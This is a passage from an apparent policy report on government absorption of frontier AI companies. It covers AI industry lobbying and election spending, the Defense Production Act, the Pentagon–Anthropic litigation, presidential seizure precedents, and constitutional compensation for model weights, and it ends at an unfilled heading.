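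On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI has separately offered the US government shares, but a minority stake would not let the government take over the company's research.

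| Position | Limits on development | Outside oversight | Loss of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Stop competing if a suitable project is close to AGI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023 | A yearly cap, as one option | International inspectors | Possible, if existing efforts joined a government project |
| Amodei, November 2026 | A waiting period; government power to block training | Required tests and evaluators inside companies | Not proposed |
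| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Agreed limits on superhuman ability | Proof of adequate safeguards | Not proposed |

The companies have moved toward accepting more supervision, but not toward giving up their property. More supervision could be enough for an international agreement that only restrains AI, but not for a merged project. A company could sincerely support every measure in Amodei's plan and still refuse to hand over its model weights.

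### Lobbying in Washington

American companies must disclose their federal lobbying spending every quarter, and Meta has regularly spent the most of the large technology companies. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) reported that it spent $8 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $5.8 million in the second. It spent another $5.8 million in the third quarter, and Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reported $6.5 million for the fourth, which brought the year's total to about $26 million. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) found that Meta again spent the most in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million.

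The specialist AI developers spend less on lobbying, but their budgets are growing faster. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, both records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) puts their combined second-quarter spending at $3.17 million, and Anthropic's six-month total exceeded its total for all of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

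These sums are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. Anthropic spent almost $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, or about one dollar for every $6,000 of revenue. This ratio assumes second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, which follows from Mowshowitz's figures of $16.8 billion for the third quarter and 45% growth over the second. If a plan for absorption threatened the company, it could multiply its lobbying budget many times over and still spend only a small fraction of its revenue.

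Six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying across the whole field at a record $130 million in 2025.

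The disclosed subjects are mostly regulation and trade. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, AI regulation and chip exports, among other subjects, in late 2025. The disclosure forms name the issues and bills but need not give the company's position, so the public record might not show that a lobbyist argued against a shared international project in a meeting about "AI policy".

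### Election money and what it bought

AI companies and their executives have also funded election campaigning, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million given by AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and related nonprofits before the 2026 midterms.

The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

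Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. The nonprofit behind it, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given the nonprofit a total of $40 million, on the condition that none of it goes toward electing a candidate, but the nonprofit can then spend more of its other donations on campaigns. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

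Meta separately put $65 million into four super PACs, which were especially active in states considering AI laws or bans on new data centers. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that two of the groups returned $25 million in the summer of 2026. Brockman reportedly canceled a further $25 million for Leading the Future.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. More than a quarter of that went to the June congressional primary of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state AI safety law. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

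After that the networks became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The most the industry spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, used the support to mock her as "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans either network backed in close races lost. On the same day voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

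One election cannot show how much difference the money made, because Democrats did well generally and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes opposition to data centers as a separate force. Spending in safe seats also gains the donor a grateful member of Congress whichever party has the majority, a benefit that election results do not measure. The industry would need far less popular support to block a pooling treaty in the Senate than to pass a law.

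Public hostility to AI would not necessarily help a government that wanted to take over the companies. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. A shared public project would need data centers of the same size, and changing the owner would not reduce the noise or the electricity bills that neighbors object to.

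### The argument from China

Companies and officials who oppose tight regulation often argue that it would let China overtake the United States. Donald Trump made this argument after meeting technology executives in September 2026. According to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026), when asked about China, he said the United States could lose its lead if it forced the companies into other countries, and that President Xi Jinping would take every data center America did not want.

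Anthropic uses the same rivalry to argue for more government action. It calls the lead of America and its democratic allies tenuous and supports tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It also wants measures against foreign companies that train their models on the outputs of American models.

The effect on pooling depends on who would be in the project. If China is the opponent, a project that includes China would give it the methods that export controls are meant to protect. The same reasoning could favor a merger among American companies, or between the United States and its allies, because it would combine chips and talent now divided among competitors. The companies' best reply is that a merger would disrupt research for months or years while Chinese developers kept working. Nobody has tested how long the disruption would last. A state that believed the race was close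 might reasonably decline to take that risk, so the reply is stronger against a sudden takeover than against Brundage's gradual one.

### Policing each other

Companies can also make state control seem less necessary by offering an alternative. On September 29, 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies signed what Zuckerberg called the White House accord. They agreed to run internal risk reviews, bring in outside auditors and evaluators, and have their boards independently review the auditors' reports. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other".

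The accord has little force. Trump called it "morally binding", but the text has no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump also promised a board to oversee the safety of AI tools but named no members. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and Amodei said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion.

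A plan for a permanent body could go further. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory organization modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. FINRA is a private organization funded by the brokerage firms it oversees. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them.

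FINRA has this power because American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Expulsion therefore puts a broker out of business. If no such law backed an AI body, a developer it expelled would carry on as before. Such a law would make the body a serious regulator, but the companies would still finance it and remain in private hands.

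A FINRA-style organization might make absorption less likely by removing one of the reasons for it. It could equally make some forms of pooling easier. It would do much of the joint safety work in Brundage's plan, and foreign governments could later join its inspections without asking anyone to sell a company.

### Opposing regulation and opposing absorption

There is ample evidence that AI companies and their investors try to limit or shape regulation. Leading the Future openly seeks light rules, and the disclosures show that companies with an interest in pending bills spent large sums. The companies do not all want the same thing, since Anthropic pays for advocacy for rules that Leading the Future's donors dislike.

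There is little evidence on whether frontier companies resist absorption. No frontier company argues directly against nationalization or a shared international project in the lobbying subjects, campaign programs or company statements described above, and none of these shows a company privately urging officials to drop such a plan. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of a frontier company resisting the American state, but it was over the terms on which the military could use the company's models, not over who owned them.

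This gap proves little about what the companies would do. They have had few concrete plans to oppose, and a company that campaigned against its own nationalization might only draw attention to the idea. Their other choices suggest reluctance. Anthropic's founders arranged to keep a majority of the votes even after giving away most of their shares, and OpenAI no longer promises to step aside. But Anthropic's founders may have wanted protection from ordinary investors, and OpenAI may have become more competitive. A company can also try to get inside a state project, as AT&T did when the United States planned its satellite system in the early 1960s.

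### Mr Cube

The British sugar company Tate & Lyle ran a well-documented campaign against its own nationalization. In April 1949 the governing Labour Party, which had already nationalized coal, the railways and electricity, added sugar to the industries it planned to nationalize. Tate & Lyle, which dominated British sugar refining, hired Aims of Industry, an organization that promoted private enterprise, to help it oppose the plan.

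The campaign's main figure was Mr Cube, a cartoon sugar lump with a sword and shield, drawn by Bobby St John Cooper. Tate & Lyle printed him on its sugar packets and delivery vans with slogans such as "Tate not State". Sugar was still rationed, so almost every household bought some, and the company could reach people at home without paying for newspaper space. The campaign also cost the company less than it appeared to, because the House of Lords ruled in 1954 that it could deduct the spending from its taxable profits.

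Labour's manifesto for the February 1950 election still proposed nationalizing sugar. The party won, but its majority fell from 146 seats to five. The government never introduced a bill to nationalize the industry, Tate & Lyle stayed private, and Labour's 1951 manifesto did not mention sugar by name.

The historian Ron Noon, in *Goodbye, Mr Cube* (2001), credits the campaign with an important part in that outcome, but it is difficult to say how large. Voters were tired of rationing and high taxes, new constituency boundaries hurt Labour, and some of its leaders, above all Herbert Morrison, already wanted to consolidate the industries they had nationalized before taking more. With a majority of five, the government would have struggled to pass any controversial bill. The steel companies also campaigned hard against nationalization, but Labour still took them over in 1951. Mr Cube probably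 increased the political risk of a measure that Labour wanted only moderately, which is a smaller achievement than stopping a determined government.

AI companies can reach the public more directly than a sugar refiner could through its packets. OpenAI could warn its users that a takeover might worsen or end the service, and those who depend on it would have a reason to listen. But people in 1949 had no particular grievance against their sugar refiner, while South Carolina's voters had one against the AI industry, so an industry mascot on their screens might have helped Andrews.

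## What legal power does the US government have over a frontier company?

How much a company's resistance matters depends on what the government can do without the company's consent. American law lets the government have its orders for AI services filled before those of other customers, demand information from developers and refuse to buy from them. No law now in force clearly lets it take a company's models and give them to a project shared with other states.

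### The Defense Production Act, part by part

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to organize industry for the Korean War. Three of the law's seven original titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains its compulsory powers. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) separates queue-jumping, which requires a company to fill a defense order before its other orders, from much broader powers. Government buyers use queue-jumping regularly, including for software. The broader powers let the president force any company capable of fulfilling a defense contract to accept it. They also let him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense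 requires.

The government used these broader powers to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has documented that presidents have barely used allocation since Korea, so its limits are largely untested. A president must also find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense before controlling its distribution in the civilian market.

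Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $10,000 about every five seconds, so prison would be the real deterrent. A company that obeys has legal protection if other customers sue over delays that result.

Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, grants and purchase commitments to American, Canadian, British and Australian businesses that expand the supply of something the military needs. In October 2026, for example, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries. A company can decline such an offer. The sums have been small by the standards of frontier AI, since the fund behind Title III is allowed to carry over only $750 million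 in uncommitted money each year. Even the Pentagon's request for about $30 billion in DPA money for fiscal 2027 is only about three fifths of what OpenAI committed to computing power in 2026.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from businesses. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. A government planning to pool its companies' AI could use the same power to learn what they have before promising to share it, but the reporting requirement would not make the companies hand over their weights.

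The title also covers voluntary agreements among companies and lets the president block some foreign takeovers, and neither provision expires. The president could use the takeover power to stop a foreign partner from buying a frontier company, but not to make the company sell to the United States.

The original Title II of the Defense Production Act let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities for defense if the need was immediate, no other source would do, and he had failed to obtain them on fair terms. The owner was entitled to compensation, and Congress let the title lapse in 1953. The remaining titles let the government direct some of what a company sells, and to whom, but they contain no express power to take the company or its property.

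### Is the act still in force?

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again for some weeks in late 2025. Congress then extended it to September 30, 2026.

A draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the act's expiration date to December 11, 2026. The stopgap funding bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026) has a division with the same title, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September after votes of 90–6 and 370–48. The refinery money came a month later. As of early December, the act appears to be in force, but it will lapse within days unless Congress extends it again.

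The House is considering a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which would extend the law to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it would limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president can declare a national emergency alone, so this requirement would be easy to meet. But it would make threatening a company with Title I in an ordinary contract dispute harder, because the president would first have to tell the public what the emergency was.

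Language to reform the Defense Production Act, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would limit control of civilian distribution to one year, extendable by 180 days. A shared AI project would probably last much longer. The bill would raise the cap on uncommitted money in the Title III fund to $2 billion and set terms for government investment in company shares, but none of the changes the Congressional Research Service describes would restore the requisition power. Some critics want a narrower law. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that a wartime measure has become a general tool for presidents to intervene in the economy.

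### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came closest to using Title I against a frontier company in February 2026. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

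That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

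On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, since the military should avoid a supply chain risk, while a DPA order is for something it badly needs.

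Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Neither invoked the DPA.

The ban on dealing with military contractors was the most dangerous measure for Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which own most of the chips Anthropic uses, also sell to the military, so the ban Hegseth announced, read literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing power. Losing the Pentagon agreement mattered much less. Spread evenly over two years, it was worth at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

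In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. His department argued in a four-page justification that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, the official who wrote the justification emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each statute.

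| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law that Congress passed over fears of sabotage of military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | March 26: the judge temporarily blocked the measures | April 8: the judges refused to suspend the designation |
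| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Next step | The government said it would appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalties. She also found that the designation did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Undisputed evidence showed that once the Pentagon has a Claude model on its systems, Anthropic can't see it, change it or switch it off. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

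The Washington judges were much more deferential. In April they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. In September the majority held that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

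For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but under Lin's ruling it cannot make contractors stop doing business with Anthropic altogether. Excluding a company does not directly help a government get that company's models into a shared project. The government could threaten exclusion to obtain consent, but Anthropic did not give in when threatened with both exclusion and the DPA. The government also still wanted Anthropic's technology. By April officials were discussing how to use its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying it.

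### What Title I could compel

Rozenshtein asks whether the DPA can require a company to provide something it does not already make, and whether a given demand is for an existing product or a new one. He wrote his analysis the day after Hegseth's ultimatum and later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

If the government only wanted priority access to Claude, and used it as other customers do, Anthropic would have little to object to. The government's authority to have its orders filled first is well established. A shared project might even benefit from this authority. The Defense Production Act's definition of national defense includes military and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, so the government could argue that a priority order for an allied project qualifies.

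A demand for the same model without usage restrictions is harder to judge. The government would argue that only the contract changes, not the weights, and that its power to allocate services covers the conditions of sale. Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of its service and that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Under the act's regulations, a company may normally reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

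The evidence in Lin's court partly supports each side. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions on the Pentagon, which suggests that they were only contract terms. But Anthropic based them on its own testing of what Claude could safely do, so it could compare them to a manufacturer's limit on how much a crane may lift.

The government would have a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restraints. A retrained model looks like a new product, and Baker argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted to make companies supply products they do not ordinarily make. The government could respond that the DPA counts developing a critical technology as a "service". The DPA would also give it a stronger legal basis than it had in 2016, when it relied on a general law about court orders and a judge refused to make Apple help the FBI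 unlock an iPhone. Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment protects its training choices as a form of speech, a question courts have not settled.

An order to hand over weights to a shared project, which Rozenshtein does not discuss, would face further problems. Most customers of a frontier company buy access to a model and never receive the weights. The government is in a better position because Anthropic already provides models for use on military systems that the company cannot access. Officials could argue that the weights are an existing product and that the order only changes the terms on which the government may pass on a copy. That argument would not cover training code or unpublished methods, which companies do not supply to customers. The project would also need a plausible link to national defense, which would be easier to show for an alliance than for Brundage's civilian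 project with many countries.

The act's history may be the strongest argument against such an order. Congress put requisition in a separate title with strict conditions and then let it lapse. That title would have had little purpose if Title I already allowed the government to take property. A forced transfer of weights would be much closer to requisition than to allocation, which decides which customers get a supply, because it would permanently give other states the company's most valuable asset.

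| Demand | Best argument for the government | Main difficulty | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority access | The act says so, and buyers do it regularly | Other customers wait longer | Strong |
| Same model, no usage restrictions | The product is the same and only the terms change | The restrictions may be part of the product | Unsettled, perhaps favoring the government |
| Retrained model | Developing critical technology counts as a service | It looks like a new product, and free speech may apply | Doubtful |
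| Weights for a shared project | The military already runs copies | It resembles the lapsed requisition power | Weak |

Rozenshtein expects that a company that received a legally doubtful order would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend it within days, because refusing carries criminal penalties. That would work reasonably well for priority access, since the company could return to its usual queue after winning, but not for weights, because a ruling a week later could not undo their transfer to foreign governments. The company would need a court order before the transfer, and its lawyers might have only hours to get one.

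### Seizure without a statute

A president who found the DPA too narrow might try to seize a company on his own authority, as Harry Truman did in April 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, so Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer asked the companies' presidents to stay on and run the mills for the government. The companies sued, and less than two months after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

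Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to seize the steel mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure. The DPA's title on requisitioning property was still in force, but Truman had not followed its procedure, which the government's lawyers called too cumbersome for the crisis. The president's role as commander in chief also did not let him take private property within the United States to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

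Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. He put Truman's action in the weakest category because Congress had provided other ways to handle labor disputes. In 1947 Congress had also decided against letting the government seize plants in such disputes.

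A president who seized OpenAI for a shared project would probably argue that Congress had been silent about AI companies. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that Congress has amended the Defense Production Act many times since 1953 without restoring the power to requisition property. Leaving Sam Altman and the staff in place wouldn't solve the legal problem, because Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer also kept the steel executives in the 1952 seizure that the Supreme Court struck down. A pooling agreement that the president made alone would not help much either, since it is not an act of Congress.

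A few old statutes still authorize seizures, and *Youngstown* does not apply when the president acts under them. The Military Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. The Communications Act of 1934 lets him take control of wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Both require compensation. A president could argue that a data center is a plant or a communication facility, but Congress wrote these laws to supply American forces and protect American communications, not to equip a laboratory run jointly with other countries.

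### Stretching old laws

The major questions doctrine gives courts a reason to resist broad readings of a statute. Under it, a government that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted that power. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to reject a plan that would have pushed power companies from coal toward cleaner sources, and in 2023 to reject the cancellation of about $430 billion in student loans. In both cases the government relied on statutory language that could be read broadly, and the Court required clearer language.

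Taking over a company worth close to $1 trillion and sharing its technology abroad would clearly raise a major question, and the word "allocate" in the Defense Production Act of 1950 would be weak support for doing so. An order for priority access would be much safer legally, because Congress plainly meant to allow such orders.

The government would have two serious replies to a challenge under the major questions doctrine. First, Congress wrote the DPA precisely to let presidents direct the economy, so a court should be less surprised to find a large power in it than in an environmental law. Second, Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The Court's rejection of Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, which Rozenshtein cites as a use of the doctrine, weakens the second reply, since tariffs are a tool of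 foreign policy. But the Washington judges' deference to Hegseth shows that some courts will give the military wide discretion, especially in wartime.

### Emergency economic powers

The emergency tariffs rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the main law behind American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

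These powers could help a government keep its AI in the country. The president could freeze a hostile investor's shares in a frontier company or stop a sale to a foreign buyer. He might also try to ban a company from sending its weights abroad, but the act exempts "information or informational materials". In 2020, judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. Export controls would be a legally safer way to keep weights in the country because they rest on a different law.

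The 1977 act is much less useful for obtaining a company's assets. When the government blocks property, the owner can't sell or use it but normally still owns it. The act allows confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack, and then only of property belonging to foreign persons, organizations or countries involved in the attack. Because foreigners own shares in some American AI companies, an aggressive administration might claim that there is a foreign interest in the companies' property. Even if a court accepted this, the government could only freeze the company, when it needs the company to keep working.

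Declaring a national emergency activates only the powers that Congress has attached to emergencies in particular statutes, and none of them clearly provides for transferring an AI company to an international project.

### What a new statute would need

Congress could grant the missing authority, subject to the Constitution. It has put a technology under sweeping public control before, through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. To survive the major questions doctrine, a pooling law would have to state explicitly that the government may acquire frontier AI assets and share them with other countries. The law should name those assets, which would have to include model weights, training code, unpublished methods, data and contracts for computing power.

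The law should identify companies by what they do, for example by how much computing power they use in training, because the Constitution forbids Congress from passing a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial. A neutral threshold would also make it harder for a company to claim, as Anthropic did, that the government was retaliating for its opinions. Companies should get notice and a hearing before they lose anything. Hegseth's measures failed in California partly for lack of a hearing. To prevent a company from deleting or moving its weights, the law could let a court place a sealed copy with a neutral custodian until it rules.

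The law should state the public use that the Fifth Amendment requires and provide the money for just compensation. It should also say that an owner who disputes the amount can sue for more but cannot stop the transfer on that ground. Otherwise a disagreement over price could hold up the project for years.

The government would need separate legal authority to share a company's assets with foreign states. The law would have to specify which countries may receive which assets, under what security rules, and how export controls and secrecy laws apply. It should also set terms for any country that leaves the project. An American agency would probably have to take the assets first and then contribute them to the project. If Congress let an international council decide which American companies to absorb, the companies could argue that Congress had given federal power to people whom no American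 official appointed or could remove.

The statute would have to account for other people's rights. It could override cloud leases and other private contracts that forbid a transfer, or let the project take over those contracts, but it would have to include protections for users' data held by the companies. It could not force engineers to join the project, but it could release those who join from their confidentiality agreements, so that they could share what they know with colleagues from other companies and countries. It could also exempt their pay from federal salary limits. If the aim were a merged project, the statute would also have to bar the companies from continuing to train rival models.

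Finally, Congress would have to decide how long the law lasts. Foreign partners would be unwise to rely on something like the DPA, which lapsed in 2025 and then depended on extensions of a few months at a time. A later Congress could repeal any pooling law. But if the law had no expiry date and set the same notice period for American withdrawal as the agreement did, the project would not end just because Congress missed a deadline.

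## What would nationalization cost, and what would the state get?

Even if Congress clearly authorized the government to take over frontier companies, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay their owners. At early December 2026 values, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business would together cost about $3.7 trillion, more than three and a half years of American defense spending. The purchase would not guarantee that the engineers stayed, and other companies would still own most of the chips.

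### What the Constitution requires

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". The public use condition rarely stops a taking. In 2005 the Supreme Court let the city of New London, Connecticut, take people's homes for a private redevelopment because the plan might bring jobs and tax revenue. An AI company's shareholders could object that a project shared with other countries serves foreigners. A court would probably still accept safety or defense as a public purpose, because Americans would benefit too.

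Just compensation is normally what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in cash. It doesn't cover what the property means to its owner, so Anthropic's founders would get nothing extra for losing control of a technology they care about. The share that gives them control carries no right to profits and might have little market value, although they could argue that a buyer would pay for control.

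When the government takes a shop's land for a road, it usually pays for the land but not for the lost trade. If it takes over the business itself, it may also have to pay for the trade. During the Second World War the Army took over the Kimball laundry in Omaha and ran it for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it couldn't serve its customers, and in 1949 the Supreme Court held that it could claim compensation for the value of those customer relationships. A government that took over Anthropic and kept selling access to Claude would similarly owe the value of a working business, which is far more than the cost of its offices and computers.

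The government might not have to pay all the compensation in cash. The 1974 rescue law for Penn Central and other bankrupt railroads paid their owners largely in securities of a new railroad. The Supreme Court accepted this because the owners could sue for any shortfall. A pooling law could likewise offer bonds or a claim on the shared project's revenue, but judges would ultimately decide whether the package was worth enough.

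### Weights and methods as property

A frontier company's most valuable property is secret information. In 1984 the US Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* that the Takings Clause can protect such secrets. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides to be able to sell them. A 1978 law let the agency use the data when considering competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The government's lawyer had argued that the Court had never held a trade secret to be property under the clause.

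The Court held that data protected as trade secrets under Missouri law were property, even though they were intangible. Monsanto's right to compensation depended on what the government had promised when it received each set of data. According to CaseMine, a legal database, data submitted between October 1972 and September 1978 could qualify, because the law then guaranteed confidentiality. Monsanto had no such guarantee for earlier data, and it submitted later data knowing how the agency might use them. The Court also accepted that helping competitors could be a public use, and it left Monsanto to sue for money instead of blocking the law.

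This reasoning applies well to model weights and unpublished training methods, as long as the company has kept them secret. Much of a secret's value comes from others not having it, so a company could lose most of that value even if it keeps its own copy. If an American agency ran a copy of Claude on a secure system, Anthropic might lose only some government sales. Sharing that copy with ten governments, some of which have AI companies of their own, could cost Anthropic much more.

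Congress might try to rely on the weakness of Monsanto's claim for its later data. It could require anyone who trains a frontier model from now on to deposit the weights for possible sharing, then argue that companies that kept training had accepted the condition. The Supreme Court narrowed that route in 2015, when it ruled that the government owed raisin growers compensation for crops they had to hand over. The government could not treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that growers received in exchange for part of their harvest. AI companies would argue that permission to train a model is not a special benefit either, while the government would compare frontier models to dangerous pesticides.

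### A threat that moves the price

Courts normally value property as of the day the government takes it. Months of debate in Congress before that day could lower the company's value, because customers might sign shorter contracts and lenders might charge more interest.

American courts try to remove this effect. In a 1943 case about land for a railroad, the Supreme Court held that owners could not claim an increase in value that came from the government's own project. In a 1961 case about a power company's land rights, it said that courts should also disregard a fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking. For a listed company, both sides would hire economists to estimate what the shares would have been worth without the plan. They would have trouble agreeing, because investors in AI companies have worried about government action since at least the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

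A genuine safety law that slowed frontier training could lower the compensation the government would owe if it later took over the companies. When the government requisitioned black pepper during the Second World War, the Supreme Court let it pay the legal maximum price, even though the owner had hoped to sell for more once price controls ended. If officials had written the safety law mainly to make the companies cheaper to take over, emails showing that motive would probably come out in court.

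Britain took a simpler approach when it nationalized its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977. It based compensation on their value in the six months before the February 1974 election, which brought the party that wanted to nationalize them to power. Owners complained that inflation had since destroyed much of that value, but they lost at the European Court of Human Rights in 1986. An American court would be much less likely to accept a three-year-old price. Anthropic also has no long price history to average, since its shares began trading only on November 19, 2026.

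### A cost estimate

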